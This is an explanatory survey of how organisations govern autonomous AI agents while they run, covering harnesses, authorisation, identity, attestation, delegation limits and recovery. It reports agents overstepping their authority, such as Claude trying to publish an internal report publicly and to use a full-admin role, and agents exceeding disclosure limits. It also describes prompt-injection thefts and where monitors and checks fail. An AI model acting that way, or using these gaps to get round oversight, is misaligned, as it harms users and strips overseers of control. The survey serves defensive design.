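# Governance requirements for runtime control of autonomous AI agents

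## What does it mean to govern an AI agent while it runs?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. Runtime governance means deciding, enforcing and recording what such an agent may do while it is running. Organisations review agents before launch, as they have long done with other software, but an agent chooses its actions after launch, often in response to material that no reviewer has seen. Most of the writing about this problem dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it comes from people who sell governance products, and several papers propose designs without testing them, so it matters whether each claim rests on argument, a working system or measurements.

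### The loop and the harness

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that reads a company's customer records, fetches competitors' prices from the web and emails the finished report. When a sales manager asks for the quarterly report, the agent runs a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

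Software around the model assembles a prompt from the manager's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function with particular arguments (look up these customers, fetch this page). If it produces a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. The results stay in the prompt, so a web page the agent fetched early on can affect the email it writes at the end. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the model's input is not a reliable record of what the agent has done.

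The software around the model is called the harness. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, Liu gives it four jobs: it stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps state between model calls, limits which actions the model can select, and holds memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. Liu contrasts this with the workflows developers built in 2023 and 2024, where code fixed the sequence of steps and the model filled designated slots. In a harness, the code fixes only the conditions under which the model may choose its own steps. A company could review the older workflows' steps line by line, but it can't review the report agent's steps until the agent has produced them.

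The model only produces text, so a tool call that reads "send this email" sends nothing until the harness runs it. Runtime governance depends on checking the call before then, when a check can still block or change the email. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checking the logs afterwards can only show that the email went out. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) similarly distinguishes software that intervenes during execution from related tools that lay out an agent's steps in advance, log them for later or filter its finished output.

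An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far on a task. For example, the report agent might read customer records, fetch a price page, draft the report, and email it. Each entry in the path contains the type of step, its input, and its output.

### Five differences from ordinary software

Kaptein and colleagues name five properties that set agents apart from the software companies already know how to govern. Agents are non-deterministic, so the same request can lead to different paths and there is no single behaviour to verify. They also choose their tools at runtime. An engineer can read a conventional service's code and list every outside call it can make, but Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) observe in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that no such list exists for an agent, because the model selects the action and composes its arguments as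 it runs. Paths also vary in length, from a few steps to thousands.

The fourth property is self-modification. An agent that can run code could write its own function for sending mail and bypass the mail tool the company monitors. Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, regard this as an emerging risk because most agents in large companies could not run code without restriction at the time. The last property is interaction with other agents. A bank may separate its advisory agent from its trading agent to keep confidential deal information away from trading. If the advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent, that information can reach the trading agent even though neither agent has broken its own rules.

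The paper is conceptual, with no implementation or experiments, and two of its authors list the company Kyvvu B.V. as an affiliation. This hardly matters for the first three properties, because they follow from how the loop works. How much the other two matter depends on what a company lets its agents do.

### What the usual safeguards can and cannot do

Companies already use some safeguards. Kaptein and colleagues review five common ones and would keep all five. To see where each fails, suppose the report agent may read customer records and email outside partners, but customer information must not leave the firm.

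The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Never email customer data without approval." This makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't block the email if the model proposes it anyway. That could happen because of a misreading or because a fetched web page contained planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

Access control stops an agent without permission to send email from sending any, whatever its model produces. But the usual permission list doesn't account for what the agent has already done. The report agent needs both the database and the mail tool, and those are enough to leak the customer list. The company could prevent this by refusing to give any agent both permissions, but then the report agent couldn't do its job.

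Many developers write guardrails into the agent's own code, such as an output filter or a step in which the model criticises its draft. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company Aurite AI builds agent governance software, call this the most common approach and structurally the weakest. A fault in the agent can also disable the check, and the same team changes both under the same pressure to ship. An agent that can run code might also write code that bypasses the check. A guardrail of this kind could in principle keep track of earlier steps, but the company would have no independent assurance that it ran.

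Content filters can sit outside the agent and inspect each message for things like identity numbers or hate speech. A filter would catch a spreadsheet of social security numbers, but it would probably pass a paragraph about which large customers are thinking of leaving. That paragraph is a leak because the agent took the information from a restricted database a few steps earlier, and nothing in the message shows where it came from.

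Kaptein and colleagues grant that a person asked to approve an agent's actions can exercise judgment that no rule could replicate if they see the whole path, but reviewers seldom do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they receive. In a controlled study by the company, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their routine prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, and after 50 or more earlier prompts the refusal rate was about 5%. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had a stake in the comparison, but the effect is large.

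Better approval interfaces may only partly help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared two of them. When a violation built up gradually, people using the paper's proposed interface gave fewer unsafe approvals, 22 of 80 against 29 of 80 with the other. When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, people gave 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each interface. These samples are too small to establish more than that the problem exists.

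### When every step is allowed

Companies normally run these checks on one step at a time, but neither step in the report agent's leak is wrong by itself, since the agent's job includes both reading the customer records and emailing a partner. The leak is a violation because of the order of the steps and what the agent carried from one to the other. Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose judging each action, before it is taken, together with the steps that led to it.

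*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a live agent exceeds an overall limit through actions that are each permitted. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, was given a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was permissible, but the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running tally reduced it to zero and blocked none of the harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any condition. Checking each step separately therefore leaves this kind of violation possible whichever model a company uses, but how often it happens varies. The tasks were synthetic, and rates in real offices could be quite different.

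Even a complete record of an agent's path through one run is not enough to detect some violations. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it reveals. Suppose it proposes slot 10 when a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when the same period is a confidential interview. Neither proposal gives away the reason by itself, but someone who compares the two can infer it. The rule concerns pairs of runs, so any single run satisfies it, and a monitor that judges runs one at a time can raise an alarm only by flagging a run that complied. Pandey and colleagues prove that any such monitor with no false alarms detects none of these violations.

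They then gave the case to nine language models acting as judges. When the judges saw one step at a time, eight never objected, and the ninth objected about as often as it did to harmless runs. When they saw both runs side by side, eight of the nine flagged the leak every time. A company that worries about such leaks has to compare runs, in operation or in an offline audit, or accept false alarms. It can also prevent the agent from accessing the reasons.

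### Principles from older computer security

Much of the proposed remedy is decades old. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information in shared computers, and the literature on agents draws on three of them. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Least privilege gives each program and user only the permissions the job requires. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless there is a positive reason to grant it.

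*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) carries these principles over almost unchanged. It extends complete mediation to every step of the agent's loop and turns fail-safe defaults into fail-closed behaviour, so that an action goes ahead only if every applicable part of the governing system explicitly allows it. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), security researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere recommend treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, with no assumption that it will behave well and with limits enforced outside it. In their view, it makes no difference whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a mistake or a model with bad aims.

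The principles are hard to apply. Complete mediation, for example, fails if one route around the check stays open, and real harnesses have such routes. Bolin notes that the sandbox confining Codex's shell commands does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

Least privilege is harder to apply, because someone has to know what the job requires. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. A language model can stand in for almost any program, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes, and agents typically get access to every tool whether or not the task requires it. To limit the report agent to the access it needs, the company would have to work out from a one-line request which records, websites and recipients the task involves. Turning ordinary language into rules that a machine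 can reliably enforce is still a research problem.

### Governing actions and aligning models

Everything so far concerns what the agent can do. Alignment is the effort to shape what the model tends to choose, mostly through training. If training worked well enough, would the outside checks become unnecessary?

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs bounded authority, because alignment is a property of the model, while authority depends on where and for whom the model is used. The same model may be allowed to write to customers at one firm but not at another, and its training doesn't determine which firm it is in. Li and Zhao (2026) formalize this in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. An action a oversteps when the authority it uses, auth(a), is not contained in A, the authority the user granted. A command to delete an account reads the same whether or not the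 user has the right to delete accounts, so they conclude that training on text cannot teach a model to tell the two cases apart.

A harness can write an agent's permissions into the prompt. In Codex, for example, one of the opening messages describes the sandbox and lists the folders the agent may write to. But the prompt cannot guarantee that the model will comply, and the model cannot establish who wrote the text it reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the second point its central reply to people who expect alignment to solve the problem. If a fetched page says that the manager wants the customer list sent to a new address, even a well-intentioned model cannot verify this from the text alone.

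*Governable Individuals* (2026), which deals with robots and other embodied agents that keep learning, notes that authorising an agent is a claim about its future behaviour, which months of good behaviour do not establish. A model update or a newly acquired skill can expand the agent's abilities without anyone noticing.

Some evidence suggests that agents overstep their authority even without an attacker. Li and Zhao cite an earlier study in which agents kept to the least authority needed on fewer than 15% of requests. This is partly because a tool with broad powers often takes fewer arguments than a narrow one, which makes the most powerful call the easiest to write. Anthropic reports two internal cases, both caught by an automated check. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, Claude was asked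 to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such conduct, which counts overstepping whether or not harm follows. These cases do not rule out the possibility that the models are simply not aligned well enough yet, but the argument about unverifiable text would still hold if that were so.

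Researchers disagree about how much the model's own behaviour should count. Li and Zhao argue that safety training can make agents worse. They cite a model trained to resist prompt injection that deleted a user account in 78% of a set of attacks, although the version without that training had refused. They therefore favour removing such training where an outside check provides the security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a milder position, that a robust model helps but security must not rest on it alone.

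The milder view fits the evidence better. When Pandey and colleagues tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to overstep, it did so in none of 100 runs because of its own behaviour, without help from any monitor. Outside checks also cannot prevent harm that an agent does within the authority it was granted. For example, the report agent could send the right partners a report full of invented figures without violating any permission.

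## Which requirements have been proposed, and what fails without each?

Oswal and Cadeddu work out what the checks around a model should establish by considering a single action, such as a payment or an email. They ask what a company needs in order to permit that action and afterwards prove what happened, and they arrive at five questions: Does the agent exist? What is it? May it do this? What happened? What is it made of?

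The proposed matching requirements are discovery, identity, governance, attestation and supply chain. Since "governance" also refers to the whole subject, "authorisation" is a clearer name for deciding whether an agent may act.

Oswal and Cadeddu's company, Aurite AI, has a stake in the list because it is testing a control system built around these requirements in a few private pilots. On its public code page, Aurite also offers Agent Verifier, a tool that checks code against security and company rules before release. The paper describes a design and reports no measured outcomes, so the list depends on the argument for each requirement.

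### Five questions about one action

Discovery, or finding the agents that exist, comes first because anyone who can call a model's programming interface can create an agent. Suppose an analyst writes an agent that uses her password to read customer records, and tells nobody. Identity checks, authorisation and record-keeping all begin when an agent contacts the governing system, and this one never does. Oswal and Cadeddu conclude that no other requirement can provide discovery, since the agents most in need of governing are the least likely to make contact. The company has to look for them, for example by searching for credential use that no known code explains.

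The same agent shows why each agent needs an identity that the company can verify. The database logs every query under the analyst's name, so nobody reading the log can tell her queries from the agent's. Discovery doesn't solve this, because a list of known agents doesn't establish which of them is making a particular request. Putting a name in the request doesn't solve it either, since the agent could write any name there. Agents need a way to prove their identity, and it has to work without a person registering each agent by hand, because some agents exist for only one task.

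An agent with a proven identity may still request something it should not have, so the company also needs authorisation. The authorisation decision must be made before the action takes effect and must take into account the details of the request. A network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not determine which payments it may make, because the amount and the recipient are inside the request.

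Attestation means keeping a record that a customer can verify with independent software. Without it, a customer who doubts that the system blocked a payment can't settle the matter with an ordinary log, because the company wrote the log and stores it. Better authorisation won't help either, because the customer doubts the authorisation system itself.

All four of these can work as intended on a compromised agent. If someone has replaced one of its software components, the agent can still prove its identity, request permitted actions and leave an accurate record. These components include the model, the prompt template and the descriptions the model uses to choose a tool, so altering a description can change what the agent does without changing its code. Supply-chain checks are meant to catch such changes, but they happen before a request, and their results can go out of date between requests.

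Aurite has not yet connected its supply-chain checks to its control system. Oswal and Cadeddu still include these checks as a requirement, arguing that a list matching exactly what they had built would only describe their own code. That is a fair defence, although the company is also piloting a separate product that analyses agents' components.

### Requirements from organisational practice and security research

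Other writers use different starting points and reach different lists of requirements. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which funded the work. They started with practices that organisations already have, rather than deriving requirements from an action, and picked four that systems of several agents put under particular strain.

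Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents that caused it and to the principals they acted for. It can fail when an agent works through an account that several people share. Authorisation means that every agent acts with a mandate from a principal. It can fail when an agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

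Oversight means the people responsible can follow what the agents are doing and intervene. It fails when agents act faster than anyone can review, or when the reasons for a decision are scattered across several agents' records. Evaluation means establishing, before launch and throughout use, that the system is fit for its purpose. Testing each agent separately is not enough, because agents that are safe individually can still fail when they work together.

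Attribution is similar to attestation but requires more. Suppose an agent serves three managers and deletes a file. Even a verifiable record of the deletion is not much use if it omits which manager the agent was working for. Oswal and Cadeddu's identity requirement establishes what software is running, but none of their five questions separately covers whom it is acting for. Reid and colleagues treat identity as underpinning all four practices and do not count it as a fifth. Oversight and evaluation have no counterpart among Oswal and Cadeddu's five questions.

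*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers, most of them about agent security, and draws three requirements from them. An agent should have only the authority its task needs, people should be able to interrupt or override it while it runs, and designers should plan for recovery from the start because they cannot rule out a security compromise.

They illustrate the approach with a hypothetical theft. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent reports of software problems and update the documentation. One report contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them, reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an outsider. Chen and colleagues identify three failures behind this:

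- Nobody had limited the agent to the project's own files, so it could read everything the developer could.
- Nobody had checked the origin of the tool server the agent used.
- The logs listed the agent's tool calls but did not connect reading the credentials with sending them, so the theft went unnoticed for days.

The missing limit on files is the most convincing of these, since a limit would have stopped the theft even with the planted instructions in place. The unchecked tool server is a weakness, but it is hard to see how it contributed, because the instructions arrived in the problem report.

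The review also suggests that researchers have neglected recovery. Of the twelve defences it compared, eleven checked tool calls in some way, but only two dealt with recovery at all. None of the ten benchmarks it examined measured how quickly a system recovers from a compromise. These counts are a rough guide, because a single analyst classified the papers and the search ended in March 2026.

### Context, control and coordination

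These lists overlap, and grouping the requirements by what they give the governing system makes the gaps easier to see. Context is what the system must know about the agent, its task, its earlier steps and the organisation to judge an action. Control is the power to refuse, change, pause or undo an action, or to stop the agent. Coordination is the rules and shared information that keep the combined behaviour of several agents acceptable.

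All three require authority and a record that someone else can check. Authority means an established link from the acting agent to a principal, with limits on what that principal granted. Without authority, a company has no basis for its decisions, and without the record, it cannot show that it carried them out.

None of the writers discussed so far uses this grouping. The nearest published scheme is by Goujon (2026), who works at IBM France. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* lists five capabilities that a largely autonomous company IT system should have: Capture, Comprehend, Choose, Coordinate and Control. The book is conceptual and contains no measurements.

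The five questions offer least on coordination, since each concerns a single agent. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, start with groups of agents that have to reach a decision together, such as five agents deciding whether a proposed computer system meets a company's compliance rules. Kang, who works at the technology company DoiT International, and Diponegoro list six requirements: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. They checked the specifications of five protocols through which agents reach tools or one another, and none fully supported any of the six. Developers could still build these functions on top of a protocol, and some agents, such as one that only writes quarterly reports, don't need voting.

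Evaluation doesn't fit under any of the headings, because it concerns the whole system and mostly happens away from any particular action. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a way to decide which requirements belong at runtime. A requirement is a good candidate if the system can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise, and a later review would come too late. Koch, an independent researcher, applies these criteria to an imagined purchasing agent. A rule that orders above €5,000 need human approval qualifies, but a rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly does not, because fairness takes judgment and is better handled through careful design, periodic audits and human review. Koch has not tested the method in a real deployment, but the distinction explains why a company can satisfy every runtime requirement and still have an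 unfair agent.

| Group | Requirement | Failure it is meant to prevent | Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Discovery | An unknown agent escapes every other check | Oswal and Cadeddu |
| Context | Supply chain | A replaced component or altered tool description goes unnoticed | Oswal and Cadeddu |
| Control | Authorisation before the action | The company learns of a forbidden action only afterwards | Oswal and Cadeddu |
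| Control | Oversight | The people in charge cannot follow the agents or intervene | Reid and colleagues |
| Control | Controllability during execution | An agent carries on after circumstances have changed | Chen and colleagues |
| Control | Recovery | Damage from a compromise spreads or remains | Chen and colleagues |
| Coordination | Membership, deliberation, voting, preserved dissent, human escalation | Agents reach a joint decision without an accepted procedure | Kang and Diponegoro |
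| Authority | Identity | Nobody can tell which agent is making a request | Oswal and Cadeddu |
| Authority | Mandate from a principal | An agent acts on a request that nobody entitled to make it has made | Reid and colleagues |
| Authority | Authority limited to the task | A misled agent reaches unrelated files and credentials | Chen and colleagues |
| Record | Attestation | An outsider has to take the company's word for what happened | Oswal and Cadeddu |
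| Record | Attribution | Nobody can find the agent or principal responsible | Reid and colleagues |
| Record | Audit and replay | Nobody can reconstruct how a group of agents decided | Kang and Diponegoro |
| None | Evaluation | Agents that passed separate tests fail together | Reid and colleagues |

### Could any of the five be dropped?

Oswal and Cadeddu claim that their set is minimal because removing any one requirement leaves a failure that the other four cannot address. They also claim that a company can build each requirement separately and that each can fail separately. Identity and authorisation pass this test easily, since a company can know exactly which agent is asking and still have no rule about what it may do, but it is less clear whether the other three pass.

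Discovery involves finding out what agents are trying to do and finding agents that never ask for permission. In Aurite's system, authorisation already does almost all of the first task. The system refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so, as the authors acknowledge, the refusal and the discovery are a single event. The argument for making discovery a separate requirement rests on the second task, which Aurite's system does not yet perform. The code for it exists as a tested library, but nothing runs it. The paper's statement that four of the five requirements are "built and running" is therefore overstated.

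How much a company needs that second half depends on its other systems. If every database and mail server rejected calls that the governing system had not approved, an undiscovered agent could do little harm there. A company where agents can use employees' passwords is far from having that protection.

Supply-chain checks also overlap with authorisation. Kaptein and colleagues treat part of the supply-chain problem as an ordinary policy. When a company registers an agent, the governing system computes a hash (a short code that changes if its input changes) of the agent's definition. It recomputes the hash at the start of each task and reports a violation if the two differ. This would catch an edited prompt or an added tool, but it could miss a provider that starts running a different model behind the same address. Oswal and Cadeddu plan a similar design, in which the authorisation check would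 use a verdict on the agent's components. The same enforcement point can therefore act on evidence about components, but that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The two papers disagree more sharply about records. Kaptein and colleagues call the audit trail a natural by-product of evaluating policies, because the system already holds the proposed action, the earlier steps and its own decision. That record is probably enough for engineers investigating a fault in their own company, but it isn't enough for a customer in a dispute, who has no reason to trust a log that the other side controls. Oswal and Cadeddu themselves accept that simple checks inside the agent are sufficient when its possible actions are few and fixed, it works within a single trusted environment, and no outsider will need convincing.

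The five requirements are therefore easier to defend as questions than as separate mechanisms. The case for them assumes that the agents are open-ended, that their number is unknown, and that outsiders are sceptical. A different problem would lead to a different list. Kang and Diponegoro call their six requirements necessary and sufficient for governance, yet the audit record is the only requirement that clearly appears on both lists.

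### What the five leave out

Oswal and Cadeddu do not claim that their five requirements are sufficient, and they concede that a sixth may exist. Their worked example shows one way the five can fall short. A customer-support agent tries to email a summary to an outside party, and a policy engine evaluates the request by the type of action and its attributes. Suppose the summary contains part of a confidential customer list that the agent read earlier, as in the report agent's leak. The company knows the agent, has verified its identity and allows it to email this recipient. The record is sound and nobody has tampered with the components, so the answers to all five questions are satisfactory even though the email would leak confidential data.

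A better answer to "may it do this?" could handle this case without adding to the five requirements. If the policy engine also considered the agent's earlier steps, it could refuse the email. That works for a single agent, but the authorisation requirement is loose enough that a company with only a list of permitted tools would also meet it.

The reply works less well for the bank's advisory and trading agents, because reviewing each agent's path more carefully doesn't reveal a breach that the agents commit only in combination. Kaptein and colleagues' policy for this case needs what they call shared governance state, a ledger of facts about all the agents, such as which of them have accessed data from one side of the barrier. None of the five questions requires such a ledger. A company could add one to its authorisation system, but it would first have to recognise that judging agents one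 by one is not enough.

Disclosure is another candidate for a sixth question, and Oswal and Cadeddu raise it themselves. To judge an email, the governing system may need to see the recipient, the subject or the whole message, so someone has to decide how much of this leaves the agent's environment. Refusing every action that no policy permits doesn't prevent overexposure, because a setting that reveals more of the message blocks no action and triggers no alert. Their companion paper, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), reports that an early version of one of their filters let through the identifier it was supposed to remove. They treat disclosure as a second decision hidden inside authorisation, but there is a good case for adding it to the list by their own standard of separate failures.

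Recovery has the strongest claim to be added to the five requirements. Aurite's system checks a kill switch at every authorisation, so an operator can stop an agent before its next action, but the switch can't undo what the agent has already done. In Chen and colleagues' example, it would neither retrieve the stolen credentials nor invalidate them. Chen and colleagues divide recovery into attribution, containment, revocation and repair. The five requirements help with the first three but don't cover repair, because Oswal and Cadeddu asked what a company needs to permit an action and prove what happened, and a company can do both without being able to repair the damage.

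## Which agent is acting, and on whose authority?

A company can't enforce limits on an agent until it knows which agent is making a request and for whom. Most companies already have accounts for employees and for software services, so the obvious step is to give the agent one of these accounts.

### Why existing accounts fit badly

Someone creates an employee's account when she joins, updates it when she changes roles and closes it when she leaves, but an agent may exist for only a single task. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a person has to register each agent first, registration becomes a bottleneck and developers run their agents outside the system. The quickest way around registration is to lend the agent an employee's password, as the analyst in the earlier example did. If a payment then goes wrong, the employee can't use the logs to show that she didn't make it.

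Service accounts at least don't implicate a person, but they suit programs with predictable needs, such as a backup program that uses the same few permissions every night. An agent picks its tools as it goes, so developers are tempted to give its account every permission it might need and leave those permissions in place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, singles out static API keys as a weak credential for agents. Such a key is a fixed secret that anyone holding it can use, so the receiving service can't distinguish the intended agent from a thief.

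### How a program proves what it is

Workload identity replaces the stored secret with an observation. A workload is a running program, and the platform underneath it can see facts about the program that the program can't choose for itself. The best-known open standard is SPIFFE, which Uber, Stripe and Netflix use in production, according to *AIP* (2026). SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, one implementation, issues a credential:

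1. An administrator registers a name and the properties a program must have to receive it, such as the user account it runs under or its location on disk.
2. A helper process on each machine proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it presents an identity document that the central server checks with Amazon.
3. When a program asks for a credential, the helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties. The program doesn't supply them.
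4. If the properties match a registration, the helper hands over a credential signed by the server.

These credentials last an hour by default for certificates and five minutes for tokens, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. Aurite's control system uses credentials that expire within minutes.

The agent then connects to the governing system over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. The governing system takes the agent's identity from the connection and ignores any name in the message. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that developers can easily lose this protection. If the harness forwards the caller's name in a message header and the governing system reads that header, the agent can again choose its own identity.

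They also write that nobody provisions anything by hand, which is true of each new copy of an agent, but somebody still has to register the type of program. Each governed agent also needs an extra container to fetch and renew its credentials, which Oswal and Cadeddu call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. *AIP*, which proposes a rival protocol, objects that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents. Aurite's pilots suggest that this objection doesn't apply to every agent.

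Workload identity also doesn't show whom the agent is working for, since two copies of the report agent with different managers can match the same registration and receive the same name. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that existing schemes bind identity to a workload, session or token, and proposes tying each tool call to the person who most recently authorised the session. That would distinguish the two managers' requests, but it wouldn't show how much each manager had allowed the agent to do.

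### The confused deputy

An agent with a proven identity and valid permissions can still use those permissions for the wrong person, which is the confused deputy problem again. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which gave the problem its name, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write files in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

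According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but could not specify which to use for a particular file.

Surapani and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen with agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment. The service has identified its caller correctly, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

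### Authority that can only shrink

The usual remedy is attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may shrink but never grow. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* states it precisely. The governing system keeps the whole delegation chain, from the original principal to the agent about to act. Each link records a set of capabilities, meaning permissions to perform particular operations on particular resources, and when they expire. If K₀ is the user's set and Kₙ the acting agent's, the effective authority is

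K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

after the system has removed expired capabilities from every set. An agent may therefore do only what every link in the chain allows.

Suppose the user in the invoice case is allowed to read mail, send it outside the company and make payments. The first agent, the planner, is allowed to read and send mail. The finance agent, which executes the request, is allowed to read mail and make payments.

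| Link in the chain | Read mail | Send externally | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effective authority | Yes | No | No |

The executor can only read for this request. The payment fails because the request came through a planner that did not have permission to make it, even though the user and the executor each did.

Tallam's system would stop this case earlier, because it requires each set to be a subset of the one before and rejects any delegation that breaks this rule as malformed. *AGENTCAP* (2026), another proposed authorisation system, does the same. If the sets are properly nested, their intersection is just the last one, but the formula still matters for expiry. In Tallam's system, a delegated permission cannot outlast the original. Suppose the user grants the planner an hour's access at 9:00, and the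 planner grants the executor an hour's access at 9:50. The second grant would on its own run until 10:50, but the user's grant expires at 10:00, which empties the intersection and ends the executor's access.

Attenuation limits how much damage a deceived agent can do, but it does not rule out the confused deputy problem. Tallam claims that it does, yet an outsider can still misuse whatever authority the agent retains. The planner in the table may read and send, so a planted message could cause it to email the invoices to a stranger without exceeding any permission set in its delegation chain. The company therefore also needs a check on how the agent uses the authority it has.

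Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with the user can also be too strict. Hardy's compiler needed to write its statistics file, which users had no right to touch, so this rule would have blocked it. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, allows an agent to combine delegated permissions with its own, provided it never passes on authority it doesn't hold. This is more practical, but it again gives the agent two sources of authority, as Hardy's compiler had. One way to reconcile the two positions would be to give the agent's own housekeeping a separate chain of authority that starts with the company, and to require each request to specify which chain it uses.

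### From capabilities to current agent frameworks

Hardy's own solution was similar. It used capabilities in the older sense, in which a capability both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, so naming the file would achieve nothing.

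Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Mark Miller later developed it into a general account of how programs can cooperate safely. In Miller's model, as *Vouchsafe* (2026) summarises it, a program has authority over an object only if it holds a reference to that object, so controlling which programs pass references to which others controls what each program can do.

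Macaroons brought attenuation to web credentials. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The construction uses a keyed hash, a function that produces a short code from a message and a secret key. The service starts with a random identifier R and a secret key K that only it knows, and each restriction adds another step:

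- s₀ = HMAC(K, R) gives full access to a store of numbered data blocks.
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "blocks 100 to 500") limits access to those blocks.
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only") also rules out writing.

The holder of the last credential has the two restrictions and s₂. She could add a third restriction by using s₂ as the next key, but she can't remove one, because that would require s₁ and the hash can't be reversed. The service starts from K, repeats the steps and checks that it arrives at the same code. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it unless one of its restrictions ties it to a particular holder. Only the service with K can verify a macaroon. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures so that others can check the chain too.

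Common agent frameworks have been slow to adopt any of this. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular ones, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limits delegated authority by default. They also found that the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, tie each token to a particular server but don't require authority to narrow as one agent delegates to another. These rules build on OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application access another on a user's behalf. Tallam points out that when an OAuth client exchanges one token for another, the new token can carry broader permissions than an intermediary in the delegation chain held.

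Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that issues a narrower token at each delegation and binds it to the receiving program's workload identity. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 in the synthetic environment when agents passed on one broad token. The size of that gap largely reflects the set-up, since the larger figure was the total number of actions available and no language model took part. More usefully, the test showed that the agent's reach depended on its task and did not grow with the size of the environment. The broker failed when an attacker could present the victim's workload identity along with a stolen token, so its security depends on a reliable identity check. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

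### Finding unknown agents and undefined actions

These checks don't cover an agent that never contacts the governing system. To find such agents, Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing incomplete lists of the code that creates agents, the programs actually running, and the credentials the company has issued. The comparison is useful for the mismatches it reveals. A running program with a credential but no known code needs urgent attention, while an agent that appears in code but never runs is harmless.

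Surapani and colleagues would also record which tools each agent can call, what data can influence it and who is accountable for it. They warn that burdensome registration procedures lead people to deploy agents without registering them, so the approved route has to be easier than bypassing it.

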